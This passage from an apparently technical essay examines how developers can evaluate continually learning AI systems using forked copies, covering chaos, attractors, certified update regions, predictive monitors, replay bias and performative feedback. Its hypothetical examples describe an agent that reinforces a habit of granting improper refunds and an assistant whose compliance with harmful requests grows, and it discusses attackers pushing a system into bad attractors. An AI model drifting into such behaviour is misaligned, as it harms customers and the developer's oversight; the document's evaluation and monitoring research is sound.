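Real systems rarely follow this formula closely. *Predictability*, a physics paper on forecasting complex systems, calls it too naive for any realistic case. The exponent λ is an average growth rate, and the actual rate fluctuates around it. λ also describes infinitesimally small differences, whereas a real copy has errors of finite size. *An extension of the Lyapunov analysis for the predictability problem* therefore replaces λ with λ(δ), the growth rate for errors of size δ, which researchers find by timing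 how long such an error takes to grow by a fixed factor. The horizon is then the sum of the times for each stage of growth. Larger errors generally grow more slowly, which lengthens the horizon. If λ in the example were 0.5 until the difference reached 0.01 and 0.1 after that, the two stages would take about 5 and 23 updates, or 28 in all instead of 9.

The same correction can make more exact copying less worthwhile. Very small errors grow very fast in turbulent fluids, and *Butterfly Effects in Turbulence* finds that forecasters would need unrealistically small initial errors to predict much further ahead.

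Pacchiardi and colleagues argue that AI learners could plausibly behave like this at every level of continual learning, because the operations that mix tokens, manage memories and update weights are all complicated and nonlinear. One step of ordinary gradient descent shows how this could happen with weights. Near a given point, the gradient for a single weight θ is roughly c·θ plus a constant, where c is the curvature of the error that training tries to reduce. After a step with learning rate η, a difference d in that weight between two copies of the learner becomes (1 − ηc)·d. With η = 0.1 and a curvature of 5, the difference halves. With a curvature of −2, as on the crest of a ridge, it grows by a fifth. With a curvature of 30, as in a narrow valley, both copies overshoot the bottom and the difference doubles in size.

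Researchers have found positive exponents in small networks. *Dynamical stability and chaos in artificial neural network trajectories along training* (2024) reports a value of about 0.33 at a high learning rate, using 500 starting points and five slightly altered copies of each. In *Scalar Representations of Neural Network Training Dynamics* (2026), networks reached 90% accuracy in the fewest passes through the data at about the learning rate where nearly every starting point became sensitive. If that carried over to deployed models, a developer who tuned the updates for speed would also make the model harder to forecast. But these networks started from random weights, while a deployed model has already been trained for a long time. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) also found that the distance between copies' weights did not grow exponentially.

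Adding randomness to the updates does not remove the difficulty, because random systems can also have positive Lyapunov exponents. Users' reactions to the system may make it more or less stable.

However, a model's weights can change chaotically without its behaviour doing so. Swapping two units in the middle of a network, along with all their connections, changes many weights but no outputs. A behavioural profile also averages over many prompts, so individual replies can vary a lot while the rates hardly move. Similarly, the Solar System is chaotic, and astronomers can't calculate the planets' positions beyond some tens of millions of years, yet they expect Earth's orbit to remain fairly stable for much longer. *Butterfly Effects in Turbulence* (2026) notes that the growth rate of a finite error can depend on how one measures the error. The refusal rate may therefore stay predictable for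 much longer than the weights, so a developer who cares about refusals should measure how fast the refusal rates of two forks separate.

The drift bound still applies to a chaotic learner. If neither the fork nor the live system can have drifted more than 2 points since the snapshot, they can't differ from each other by more than 4. Chaos makes it hard to predict where the system will go within that range.

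### More than one place to settle

Evaluators could also misjudge a perfectly stable learner if it can settle into several patterns of behaviour and they have seen only one. In dynamical systems theory, an attractor is a set of states that a system moves towards, and its basin is the set of starting points that lead there.

Pacchiardi and colleagues illustrate this with the Hopfield network, a simple memory made of units that are either on (+1) or off (−1). Every pair of units has a connection, which is positive if the two units match in the stored pattern and negative if they differ. The network updates one unit at a time. It multiplies every other unit's value by its connection to that unit, adds the results, and switches the unit on if the total is positive and off if it is negative.

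Suppose a network of six units stores the pattern on, on, on, off, off, off. If it starts with one or two units wrong, the combined influence of the correct units fixes them. There are 22 starting states with at most two wrong units, and all of them lead to the stored pattern. But if the network starts with four or more wrong units, it ends in the opposite pattern (off, off, off, on, on, on). This second pattern exists, even though nobody stored it, because the connections record only which units match, and the same units match in both patterns. An evaluator who tried only the 22 states might wrongly conclude that the network always recovers, because none of those runs ends in the opposite pattern.

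Continually learning systems could have attractors for several reasons. Training can settle in any of many local minima, where every small change makes the error worse. A long conversation can lock a model into one way of responding. Notes can also reinforce themselves. The furniture shop's agent might read its note about immediate refunds, grant one, receive the customer's thanks and write a second note saying the approach works. Random variation might break a weak habit, but grateful customers would strengthen it.

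This matters particularly for forked evaluation because all forks of a snapshot start from the same state. Forks that learn from ordinary traffic may all stay in the basin that the live system already occupies. That is reassuring if the live system also gets ordinary traffic, since a system in a harmless attractor tends to return to it after small disturbances. But the forks' behaviour provides little evidence about another customer's copy with a different history, or about what happens if an attacker keeps sending unusual inputs until the system leaves the basin. The resulting bad behaviour may persist long after the attack ends.

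### What a set of test runs can establish

Evaluators can show that a system is chaotic or has multiple attractors much more easily than they can rule out either problem. Pacchiardi and colleagues point out that one pair of runs can demonstrate chaos, and one run that settles somewhere new can reveal another attractor. Proving that neither problem exists requires a claim about every state the system could reach, including untested ones. The boundaries between basins may also be fractal, so even states very close to a tested one may lead to a different attractor.

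To show that a learner is chaotic by comparing two forks, an evaluator has to give both the same traffic and the same random draws, or they will separate for reasons other than chaos. The difference between them also has to keep growing exponentially over several updates, since two forks can move apart at a steady rate in a system that isn't chaotic.

A developer can estimate how common bad outcomes are without proving that they never happen. If 300 learning forks receive independently sampled traffic and all end well, the developer can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of such runs would end badly. For a company with 50,000 separately learning copies, 1% would be 500 bad ones. The estimate also assumes that live traffic resembles the sample, and an attacker can deliberately send traffic that doesn't.

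### Designing updates that are easier to predict

Theory cannot rule out chaos or multiple attractors, and how often they occur in real AI learners is an empirical question. Pacchiardi and colleagues acknowledge the view that no general-purpose learner can avoid them, but say that nobody has the evidence to settle this yet. They suggest that developers meanwhile look for update mechanisms that make evaluation easier.

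One candidate is a contractive update rule, which brings any two states closer together when they receive the same input. If each update multiplies the difference between the states by at most q, with q below 1, a difference of δ shrinks to at most q^h·δ after h updates. With q = 0.9, it falls to a tenth in about 22 updates, so small copying errors fade. If differences in traffic add at most 0.01 to the difference between the states at each update, that difference settles at no more than 0.01/(1 − 0.9) = 0.1.

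Contraction makes a learning fork a better guide to the live system, but it doesn't keep the live system close to its snapshot. Two copies could agree perfectly while both learn to grant improper refunds. Contraction also interferes with learning, because it shrinks the difference between a system that learned something in March and one that didn't at the same rate as a difference caused by a copying mistake. A system that should remember a customer's allergy for years can't be strictly contractive in the part of its state that stores that fact.

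The system's objective involves another trade-off. If the objective is to seek novelty, the system will visit more of its possible states, so evaluators are more likely to discover other attractors, but small differences between copies may grow faster. If the objective is to minimise surprise, the system should be steadier, though it may settle into an attractor that is hard to leave.

Gated adaptation limits how much a system can learn before evaluators check it again. Pacchiardi and colleagues would set the limit at the horizon over which predictions are reliable. Barez similarly proposes restricting how far a model may move from its evaluated state. If the developer knew L, they could set the limit directly from the drift bound, and the system could keep learning until the lengths of its updates added up to Δ/L. Without L, the developer has to choose a limit by experiment.

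A circuit-breaker pauses learning, or rolls the system back to an earlier state, when a monitor detects that the system is becoming unpredictable or approaching an unfamiliar attractor. Rollback is useful for forked evaluation because, if the developer restores the whole saved state of a tested snapshot, the old results describe the system again, except where its users or tools have changed. However, the system loses everything good it has learned since the snapshot, the same traffic could push it in the same direction again, and rollback depends on somebody noticing the problem.

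### Certified update regions

A stricter approach is to calculate in advance which updates are safe. Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Safe Model Updates*, look for a region around the current weights in which every possible model meets a chosen requirement. As long as the weights stay inside, it doesn't matter what data the model learns from or which training method the developer uses. The procedure works as follows:

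1. Choose a requirement that can be scored on a set of examples, such as at least 90% accuracy on a task the model has already learned.
2. Give each weight a lower and an upper limit. Together these limits form a box around the current weights.
3. Calculate the range of outputs that any weights in the box could produce, one layer at a time. Then assume the worst, with the right answer getting its lowest possible score and every wrong answer its highest. If the right answer still wins, the example counts as correct for the whole box.
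4. Enlarge the box for as long as the worst-case accuracy meets the requirement. An optimiser alternates between widening the limits and raising the penalty for breaking the requirement.
5. Check the finished box with the actual accuracy measure, because the optimiser uses a smoother substitute, and allow for the limited number of examples.
6. Let the model learn. Whenever an update would take a weight outside its limits, move that weight back to the nearest limit.

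A small calculation illustrates the third step. Suppose the right answer's score is twice a weight that lies between 0.9 and 1.1, and the wrong answer's score is twice a weight between 0.4 and 0.8. The right answer scores at least 1.8 and the wrong one at most 1.6, so every model in the box gets this example right. If the optimiser widens both ranges by 0.1 on each side, the right answer might score only 1.6 and the wrong one as much as 1.8, so the example no longer counts as one that every model in the box gets right.

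The allowance for sampling in the fifth step is √(ln(1/β)/(2N)) for N independent examples and a failure probability of β. With 10,000 examples and β = 1%, it is 1.5 percentage points. To protect several earlier tasks, the developer keeps the weights inside the overlap of those tasks' boxes.

For a forked evaluation, this would solve the problem of L by directly calculating the worst case near the snapshot. A certified result would hold as long as the weights stayed in the box and the inputs came from the same distribution. It would hold even if the updates were chaotic, because every point in the box would satisfy the requirement.

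Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues tested the method on models much simpler than a chatbot. For handwritten digits, they certified updates to a network with two convolutional layers and one other layer as it learned five pairs of digits in turn. For photographs, they trained a larger network, ResNet18, on the first task and then changed only its final layer. For text, they trained hate speech classifiers on representations from five companies' language models, then adapted the classifiers to five other datasets. They ran similar tests on sentiment in several languages. The language models stayed frozen, and the certificates covered only the linear classifier on top.

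The method often matched the accuracy of ordinary techniques for preventing forgetting, while guaranteeing a useful minimum accuracy on the original task. But a safe box can leave little room for learning. In one ablation with digits, a model restricted to the basic box reached only 20% accuracy on its second task. When the researchers used a small sample of the second task to decide which weights should have room to move, accuracy rose to 73%, although it varied widely between runs. A developer could take such a sample from last week's traffic, but it wouldn't help with new kinds of requests.

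Applying the method to a whole language model is difficult because the calculated ranges become looser as a network gets deeper and wider. The early layers may have almost no freedom to change. The certificates also cover only the written requirement. A model could keep its accuracy on every old task while getting much better at exploiting security holes, and it could meet a requirement of 90% average accuracy while starting to fail on a small group of cases it used to handle. None of the experiments involved a model generating text, using tools or learning through notes.

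### Forecasting the profile

A developer who can't restrict the updates can try to predict their effects. Pacchiardi and colleagues propose predictive monitors, which forecast the learner's later behavioural profile from its current state and one or more upcoming inputs. For instance, a monitor might estimate the probability that the learner's hacking ability will exceed a threshold after the next thousand conversations.

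Evaluators would train the monitor on sandbox runs. Each run supplies many examples that pair a state and the interactions after it with the profile measured later, so the monitor can learn to predict the profile even if nobody understands how the learner works inside. The monitor's probabilities should be calibrated, so that changes given a 20% probability happen about 20% of the time. It should raise an alert when the learner's path becomes less predictable or the inputs look like an attempt at manipulation.

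Short forecasts are easier because the inputs may already exist. If a model learns in batches, each batch is recorded before the developer applies the update, so the monitor can examine it first. For a forecast several weeks ahead, the inputs don't exist yet, and the monitor has to predict how the learner's replies will affect what users send next. The monitor can also fail for the same reasons as a learning fork. A monitor trained in one basin has no examples of what happens in another, and no amount of training data can extend a forecast far beyond a chaotic system's prediction horizon.

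Pacchiardi and colleagues cite one working example, which covers learning within a single context. In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025) gave language models up to 128 examples of an assistant answering questions in character, including as a psychopath or a narcissist. Each question asked whether a statement was something the assistant would say. The researchers then measured how likely the model was to answer the next question in the same character. They also used steering, which adds a chosen pattern to the model's internal activity to strengthen or weaken a trait.

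Their equation treats the examples as evidence that gradually changes the model's belief about which character it should play:

log odds = a·m + b + γ·N^(1−α).

The log odds are the logarithm of the probability of answering in character divided by the probability of not doing so. N is the number of examples, m is the strength of the steering, and b reflects how unlikely the character was at the start. The constants a and γ set the effects of steering and examples, while α makes each further example count for less. The model becomes more likely than not to play the character when the log odds reach zero, which happens at

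N* = (−(a·m + b)/γ)^(1/(1−α)).

With invented values of b = −4, γ = 1 and α = 0.5, and no steering, the model answers in character 2% of the time with no examples, 12% after 4, 50% after 16 and 88% after 36. An evaluator who tested it with no examples and then with one would see a rise from 2% to 5%, and might expect only slow change from then on. The equation predicts the later, steeper rise because it works with log odds, which change much more evenly, so a sudden change in behaviour is not necessarily chaotic.

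On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a fairly small open model, the equation's predictions for held-out data correlated at 0.98 with the measured probabilities, averaged over five characters. For the number of examples at which the model switched character, the correlation was 0.97. These fits are impressive, but the researchers held out particular steering strengths, so the equation had been fitted to the full range of context lengths at other strengths. Forecasting the model's behavior over the next hundred examples from the first ten would be harder, and closer to what a monitor would have to do.

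Bigelow and colleagues also fitted the equation to averages over many contexts, not to individual conversations, and considered only two possibilities at a time. In the persona tests, every example pointed towards the same character, whereas a live system learns from users who want different things. The model never updated its weights or kept notes between sessions. A monitor for a system that does either would first have to predict what each update will store.

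## Why a recorded stream differs from the one the learner would have met

What users send next depends partly on the replies they have received. A log of past traffic contains their reactions to the live system's replies, but not their counterfactual reactions, which are the ones they would have had to other replies.

Suppose the furniture shop's live agent asked for a photograph of a broken lamp, and the customer sent one and left a thumbs-up. If a learning fork refunds the lamp at once during a replay, it still receives the recorded photograph and thumbs-up. It could then write a note that customers like immediate refunds and send photographs anyway, though no customer in the log responded to an immediate refund that way.

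A perfect copy has the same problem because replies are random draws. If the live system uses replies A and B equally often, and users approve of A 80% of the time and B 20% of the time, half of the logged replies get approval. When the fork draws its own replies but receives the logged feedback, that feedback doesn't depend on which reply the fork chose, so A and B both appear to get approval 50% of the time. The fork would then have no reason to develop the preference for A that the live system would learn.

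Verbatim replay keeps the old replies paired with the feedback they received, so the fork learns from consistent experience. But the live system's behavior produced that experience, and a fork that behaved differently would have had different replies and feedback to learn from.

### Keeping only the events that match

Engineers of recommendation systems faced this problem before chatbots were common. A news site that shows a visitor one article can record whether the visitor clicked on it, but not whether they would have clicked on another. Researchers call this a contextual bandit problem. The algorithm uses information about the visitor to pick one of K actions, and receives a reward for that action only.

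*A Contextual-Bandit Approach to Personalized News Article Recommendation* (2010) outlined a way to test a new algorithm on such logs. Li, Chu and colleagues (2010), in *Unbiased Offline Evaluation of Contextual-bandit-based News Article Recommendation Algorithms*, analysed the method and checked it against live traffic. This replay estimator works as follows:

1. Show some visitors an article chosen at random, with equal probability for each of the K articles. Log the visitor's details, the article and whether they clicked.
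2. Go through the log in order and let the new algorithm choose an article for each visitor.
3. If it picks the logged article, count the payoff and let the algorithm learn from the event.
4. If it picks another article, discard the event and leave the algorithm unchanged.
5. After T matches, divide the total payoff by T.

The fourth step ensures that the learner never receives feedback on something it didn't do. The estimate is unbiased, meaning correct on average, if the events are independent draws from one fixed distribution, so that what one visitor sees has no effect on the next, and if the logging system chose uniformly at random. The replay then keeps each event with probability 1/K, whatever the event contains, so the kept events are a fair sample. Li and colleagues prove that any given history of T events is exactly as likely in the replay as in a live run of the algorithm.

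The proof assumes an endless log. With a finite log, the number of matches is random and the estimate may be slightly biased. Getting T matches with K articles takes K × T logged events on average, so 10,000 matches with 20 articles take about 200,000 events. If the logging was random but not uniform, evaluators can correct for that by discarding even more events.

Li and colleagues tested the estimator on Yahoo's front page, using about 40 million events from ten days in November 2009. Its click rates were very close to those among live visitors. For algorithms that learned as they went, the researchers calculated the ratio of the replayed click rate to the live one each day. The ratios for two simple learners rose and fell together over 16 days, with a regression slope of 1.019, where 1 would be perfect agreement. A more complex learner gave a slope of 1.113 over 18 days. Replay therefore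 worked well for comparing learners but was less reliable for absolute click rates, partly because Yahoo sometimes forced an article onto the page under business rules that the log didn't record.

An average can also be a poor description of what a learner does. Li and colleagues describe an algorithm that makes a permanent choice between two actions after seeing the first visitor. Half of its runs earn the full payoff every time and half earn nothing, so the correct average of 0.5 describes none of them. A longer run still shows only one outcome, so seeing both requires repeated runs.

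A language model's reply is very unlikely to match the recorded one word for word. Evaluators can sort replies into a few kinds, such as refusing, asking a question and complying, but they then have to assume that users react the same way to all replies of one kind.

### Conversations with several steps

In a conversation, the fork has to match the log at every step, because each user message depends on the replies before it. With 10 equally likely actions and 5 steps, the chance of a full match is 1 in 100,000. A million logged conversations would yield about ten matches, far too few to measure an outcome that occurs in 3% of conversations.

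Importance weighting uses partial agreement as well. Let μ be the probability with which the live system chose each action and π the probability with which the fork would have chosen it. As Liu, Bacon and Brunskill (2019), in *Understanding the Curse of Horizon in Off-Policy Evaluation via Conditional Importance Sampling*, set out, the weight for step t is

ρ(t) = π(a(t) | s(t)) / μ(a(t) | s(t)),

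where a(t) is the action and s(t) the situation in which the system took it. The estimate from N logged conversations of T steps is

(1/N) · Σ ρ(1)·ρ(2)·…·ρ(T)·R,

where Σ adds up the conversations and R is the outcome of each, for example 1 if it ended in an improper refund and 0 if it didn't. A conversation that the fork would have produced twice as often as the live system counts double. The live system must have had some chance of taking every action that the fork might take. If it never granted a refund without a photograph, the log has nothing to reweight.

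The trouble is that the weights multiply. Suppose that at each step the live system chooses between two actions equally often, while the fork chooses the first 80% of the time. The weights are 1.6 and 0.4. They average 1, as they should, but their squares average 1.36, and this figure multiplies with every step:

| Steps | Average squared weight | Fork conversations giving similar precision to a million logs |
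|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.7 | about 215,000 |
| 20 | 469 | about 2,100 |
| 50 | 4.8 million | fewer than one |

After 50 steps, a few conversations with very large weights determine the result. Liu and colleagues show that, under mild assumptions, the variance of this estimator grows exponentially with the number of steps.

Two refinements sometimes help. Per-decision weighting multiplies each reward only by the weights up to that moment, since later choices can't affect earlier rewards. But Liu and colleagues construct a two-step example in which this raises the variance from 0.12 to 0.24, and *Using Options and Covariance Testing for Long Horizon Off-Policy Policy Evaluation* (2017) proves that the method's error can still double with every step. The other refinement replaces the long product with a comparison of how often each system reaches a given situation and acts in a given way. In some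 cases, the variance then grows only with the square of the number of steps. But this works by pooling different routes to the same situation, and conversations offer few such routes because the situation includes everything said so far.

Every token a language model writes is a step. If an update raises the average squared weight to 1.001 per token, it compounds to about 20 over a conversation with 3,000 tokens of replies, and a large log is still useful. At 1.01 per token, it compounds to more than nine trillion. Importance weighting can therefore evaluate a fork that has barely changed since the snapshot, but the developer usually wants to evaluate later forks.

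### When the system changes who asks

Matching and weighting both assume that the fork would have received the same opening requests as the live system. This assumption can fail when predictions affect the outcomes they predict, which *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls performative predictions. For example, a bank that predicts a high risk of default charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely.

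Perdomo and colleagues write D(θ) for the distribution of data that arises when a model with weights θ is in use. If ℓ(z; θ) is the model's loss, or error, on an example z, a model is performatively stable when

θ(PS) = argmin over θ of E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z drawn from D(θ(PS)).

The model has the lowest average loss on the data that its own use produces, so a developer who retrains on that data gets the same model.

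Repeated retraining converges to a single stable model if ε < γ/β. Here ε limits how far the data can shift for each unit of change in the weights, γ is the minimum curvature of the loss, and β limits how fast the loss's gradient changes with the weights or the data. Each round of retraining, including the users' reactions, multiplies the distance between any two models by at most εβ/γ, so the update is contractive and the differences die away if this factor is below 1.

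Without these conditions, retraining may never settle. In one of the paper's examples, the outcome is 0 whenever the model predicts 0.5 or more, and 1 whenever it predicts less. Repeated retraining then alternates forever between predicting 1 and predicting 0. Pacchiardi and colleagues point out that even very simple reinforcement learners can cycle or become chaotic when their environment responds to them.

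A hypothetical assistant illustrates what replay misses. At the snapshot, it receives 200 harmful requests a week and complies with 10% of them. Users reward it for complying, so each week's learning sets its compliance rate to 5% plus 0.05 percentage points for every harmful request that week. Other users also hear that it complies, and each additional percentage point of compliance attracts ten more harmful requests a week.

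The developer repeatedly replays the recorded week to a learning fork. Each replay contains the same 200 harmful requests, so the fork's compliance rate rises to 15% and stays there. The live system also reaches 15%, but it then receives 250 harmful requests, learns to comply with 17.5% of them, and attracts more.

| | Harmful requests a week | Compliance rate | Harmful replies a week |
|---|---|---|---|
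| At the snapshot | 200 | 10% | 20 |
| Replay forecast | 200 | 15% | 30 |
| Live system once settled | 300 | 20% | 60 |

The live system settles because each extra point of compliance brings ten more requests, which add half a point the following week. This factor of 0.5 corresponds to εβ/γ. If each point brought 30 requests, the factor would be 1.5, and the rate would climb to 15%, 22.5%, 33.8% and keep climbing. The replay forecast would still be 15%, because the recording contains no information about how requests respond to compliance.

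A stable model can still be harmful. An assistant that settles at 60 harmful replies a week is stable, and *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives an example in which methods for finding stable models converge to the one with the highest performative risk, which is a model's average loss on the data that it brings about.

The convergence condition also doesn't carry over directly to large networks, whose loss has no minimum curvature of this kind. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) makes the data depend on the model's predictions instead of its weights. This suits chatbots better, since users see only the replies.

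More recently, Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, dropped all assumptions about how people respond. They consider a learner with low regret, meaning that its average loss over time approaches that of the best fixed model in hindsight. If a developer picks at random among the learner's successive models, the mixture is stable, meaning that no single model would have done noticeably better on the data the mixture attracted. A learner can therefore be stable on average even if no single snapshot represents it, which is a reason to test snapshots from many dates. But they derive this guarantee for learners with convex losses, where every local minimum is also a global one, and we can't assume that a deployed chatbot has low regret.

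### How much people adapt

*Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems* (Jahani, Manning and colleagues, 2024) measured this effect in an experiment with image generators. The researchers asked 1,893 people to reproduce a target picture by writing prompts, with at least ten attempts each and a bonus for the best fifth. They randomly assigned each person to DALL-E 2 or the more capable DALL-E 3 without saying which, and a language model rewrote the prompts of some DALL-E 3 users. They then generated ten images from each prompt and scored how closely the images resembled the target.

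People using DALL-E 3 did better than people using DALL-E 2, but replaying the DALL-E 2 users' prompts on DALL-E 3 produced only 51% of the improvement. The other 49% came from people writing different prompts because they had seen what the newer model could do. A developer who relied on the replay would have underestimated the improvement by about half.

The experiment took place in December 2023 and compared two separate models, so it didn't measure how much users adapt to a system that changes a little each day. Each prompt was also processed without the earlier ones, whereas a chatbot's user can refer back to earlier turns. But people adapted within about 25 minutes, without instruction and at all levels of skill, so a developer shouldn't expect months of recorded prompts to stay representative after the system has visibly improved.

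### What simulated users restore

Simulated users and imitation tools react to what the fork does, so they solve the counterfactual problem within a conversation to the extent that they are accurate. But simulating conversations doesn't by itself reproduce changes in who sends requests. If the developer of the invented assistant simulates 200 harmful requests every week, the fork will again settle at 15%, however lifelike each conversation is. To forecast 20%, the developer also has to simulate how the assistant's reputation spreads and how many people respond to it.

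Simulating users also introduces error. Li and colleagues preferred logs because a simulator only roughly approximates real users, and its bias makes the results hard to trust. Nakash and colleagues describe one form of this bias, "benevolence bias", in which model-played users tend to cooperate more than people do. For example, a refund agent will look safer than it is if the simulated customers never argue with it.

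Other researchers have built simulated users who insist, manipulate or act maliciously. The developer must then decide how many difficult customers to include, and that choice can matter as much as the agent's behaviour. If an agent grants improper refunds to 2% of polite customers and 10% of insistent ones, its overall rate is 2.8% when 10% of customers are insistent and 4.4% when 30% are.

The clearest way to measure the gap is to give people and simulated users the same goals and the same agent, then compare their conversations. Nakash and colleagues report error rates for their simulator, but a model judged the errors by comparing messages with the task's purpose, so the rates don't measure how closely the simulator resembles people. Jahani and colleagues offer indirect evidence that models can misjudge what people want. When GPT-4 rewrote the participants' prompts, 58% of the improvement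 from DALL-E 3 disappeared. GPT-4 is an old model, and rewriting a prompt isn't the same as playing a user, but it made the results worse even though it had the person's own words to work from.

A developer can check the simulator with less effort by using the logs. The simulator reads a recorded conversation up to one of the customer's messages, then writes its own version of that message. The developer compares how often real and simulated customers argue, give up or supply what the agent asked for. This comparison is fair because both are responding to the same agent replies. But it covers only one message at a time, so it can miss small errors that build up over a conversation. The simulator also needs a goal, and if the developer infers that goal from the whole recording, the goal may reveal what the customer did next.

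Developers can limit how much they simulate by following the recording until the fork's reply differs in kind from the logged one, then switching to a simulated user. Imitating the tools is easier than imitating the user, as Jackson and colleagues found for coding, but it still takes work. Nakash and colleagues note that each new test task needs matching tools, rules, database entries and a coherent customer story, so evaluators tend to repeat a fixed set of tasks. Repetition measures how consistently an agent performs those tasks but covers little of the variety of problems real customers bring.

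### What the log leaves out

A log also leaves out what users wanted from the live system but never requested. For example, customers who know that the agent can't change a delivery address will phone instead, so the log contains few such requests, and a fork that has learned to change addresses gets little practice or testing on them. The log also contains no requests from people who had stopped using the service.

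Filters also remove some requests before they reach the model. If an input filter blocks obvious attempts to obtain malware, the attempts that remain in the model's log are mainly subtle ones. Replaying that log is a reasonable test of the model behind the same filter, but a poor test of what the model would do if somebody loosened the filter.

User deletions can bias even a simple failure rate. Suppose 100 of 1,000 conversations went badly, and users deleted 40% of the bad ones but only 5% of the rest. The log retains 60 bad conversations and 855 others, so the failure rate appears to be 6.6% instead of 10%. A developer who knows the deletion rates can correct this with importance weights, weighting each remaining bad conversation by 1/0.6 and each of the others by 1/0.95. If users deleted every conversation of some kind, weighting can't correct for the loss because the log has none left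 to weight.

Deletion also causes a problem because the live system may have updated itself on a conversation before the user deleted it. A learning fork that replays the remaining log will miss that update, so it can end up different from the live system even with the right snapshot and update rule. Where privacy rules allow, developers can at least count blocked and deleted conversations by date and broad type, so that they know how much is missing.

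### Choosing a stream for the question

Verbatim replay is valid for questions about experience the live system had, and for questions about the fork's next reply at a recorded point. If the answer depends on how someone would react to a new reply, the developer needs a stream that changes in response to the fork's replies.

| Question | Suitable stream | Main condition or weakness |
|---|---|---|
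| What did last week's traffic teach the live system? | Verbatim replay into a learning fork | The log must be complete and the update rule the same |
| How would the fork reply at this point in a real conversation? | Verbatim history, then one new reply | Users may no longer bring the same requests |
| Would a customer who argues get an improper refund? | Simulated customer and tools | The customer may be too cooperative |
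| How will the system behave after another month of learning? | Simulated population that reacts to the system | The developer has to estimate who will come and what they will ask |
| Would the fork comply with a request that nobody has made? | Requests written by evaluators | The result gives no estimate of how often users would ask |

Verbatim replay only partly answers some questions. A developer who suspects that one conversation caused a change can replay the week without it and compare the result with a fork that included it. The difference shows what that conversation contributed to the learning, with the rest of the log held fixed. But if the conversation had never taken place, the live system might have answered later customers differently, and they might have written different messages.

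## Experiments in which copies of one model are trained apart

Users' reactions and chance both cause a learning fork and the live system to diverge. Even with the same kind of traffic, the two usually learn from it in a different order, on different hardware and with different random draws. Researchers can measure the effect of chance by copying a partly trained model, training the copies separately and then comparing them. These experiments are the closest laboratory counterpart to running a learning fork beside its original, although most use small models and none involves real users.

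### When the fork is made

Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019) applied this design to image classifiers in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*. They trained a network for k steps, made two copies, and trained both to the end with the same images and settings. The two runs differed only in the order of the images and the small random alterations made to each image.

To compare the finished copies, the researchers mixed their weights. If W1 and W2 are the two sets of weights and E is the error rate, then

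W(α) = α·W1 + (1 − α)·W2

barrier = max over α of E(W(α)) − ½·(E(W1) + E(W2)),

where α runs from 0 to 1. The error barrier is the largest rise in error on the straight line between the copies. If it is close to zero, both copies lie in one connected region of good solutions. If it is large, they have found separate solutions, and a mixture of the two doesn't work. Frankle and colleagues tested 30 mixtures per pair and called a network stable if the barrier stayed below 2 percentage points, averaged over nine combinations of starting weights and data order.

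All but the smallest network were unstable when forked at the start of training. ResNet-20, a small image classifier, gets about 8% of its test images wrong, but on the line between two copies the error rose to 90%, the level of random guessing among ten kinds of image. The barrier was therefore about 82 points. Forks were stable if made after 3% of training for ResNet-20 and 1.5% for VGG-16. ResNet-50 and Inception-v3, which learned from a much larger set of photographs, had to be forked later, after 20% and 16% of training.

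Copies forked later also have less time to separate. To test whether this explained the result, Frankle and colleagues repeated the experiment on ResNet-20 and VGG-16, giving the copies a full-length training run no matter when they were forked. The barriers were indistinguishable from before, so the result depended on the state of the network at the fork.

Networks separated by a high barrier can still have similar test scores. Separately initialised ResNet-20 networks had a mean accuracy of 91.7%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points. For forked evaluation, it matters more whether copies in the same region behave alike. In *Deep learning versus kernel learning*, Fort, Dziugaite and colleagues (2020) measured how often two copies labelled the same test image differently. They divided this rate by the rate expected if the copies made their errors independently. The resulting distance is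 0 if the answers are identical and 1 if the errors are unrelated. For example, two classifiers that are each wrong on 8% of images with ten possible labels would disagree on about 15% of them if their errors were unrelated. If they actually disagreed on 6%, their distance would be about 0.4.

The barrier between copies of ResNet-20 fell to almost zero when the fork came after two or three passes through the training data. Their answers also became more alike, but the copies still disagreed on some images. A developer who finds no barrier between a learning fork and the live system therefore can't assume that the two answer every question the same way.

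### A single altered weight

In these experiments the copies received different noise throughout. Kwok and colleagues removed the noise to find out how much a small copying error matters by itself. They gave two copies the same data in the same order, made the hardware's calculations deterministic, and altered one copy once. Without the alteration, the copies stayed identical.

Kwok and colleagues found that changing one weight at the start of training created a barrier between two ResNet-20 networks, even though the change was much smaller than ordinary hardware rounding noise. *Reproducible by Seed?* (2026) cites a similar result by Summers and Dinneen, in which changing one bit in the initial weights led to a very different final model. But when Kwok and colleagues made the same change 0.5% of the way through training, the barrier was much lower. Halfway through, only changes of about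 a tenth of the network's initial scale affected it. The altered and unaltered networks all scored between 88% and 90% on the test images.

A deployed model has finished its initial training, so the fine-tuning experiments are more relevant. Kwok and colleagues took a ResNet-50 trained on one set of images, altered a copy at the beginning of fine-tuning, and trained both copies on another set for 20,000 steps:

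| Size of the alteration, relative to the initial weights | Final distance between the copies' weights | Barrier |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 39.4 | 0.00 |
| 0.001 | 39.5 | 0.00 |
| 0.01 | 40.4 | 0.00 |

An alteration a thousand times larger increased the final distance by less than 3%. By the end of training, the distance between the weights depended very little on how accurate the copy had been, yet there was no barrier between the two networks. This gives developers a reason not to judge a learning fork by how far its weights are from those of the live system. In BERT, an older language model, the researchers found little or no relation between the distance and the barrier.

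Language models were also less predictable than image classifiers. On two of five language tasks, the most heavily trained BERT checkpoint had the largest barriers, even though one would expect longer initial training to make a model steadier. The researchers saw a similar pattern when they fine-tuned OLMo-1B, a model with about a billion weights, on school mathematics from checkpoints taken after 4 billion, 1.5 trillion and 3 trillion tokens. Kwok and colleagues suspect that long training makes some models brittle, but they averaged only two runs per fine-tuning setting and didn't test the explanation. Developers train commercial models on at least as much text, so they can't assume that a finished model is in the stable phase.

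### The same score from different answers

Studies that train a language model repeatedly compare scores and answers instead of barriers, which are hard to translate into anything a user would notice. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025) measures both how much a model's overall score varies between runs (the macro level) and how often the runs give the same answer to the same question (the micro level). Two models that each answer 800 of 1,000 questions correctly may have anywhere from 600 to 800 correct answers in common.

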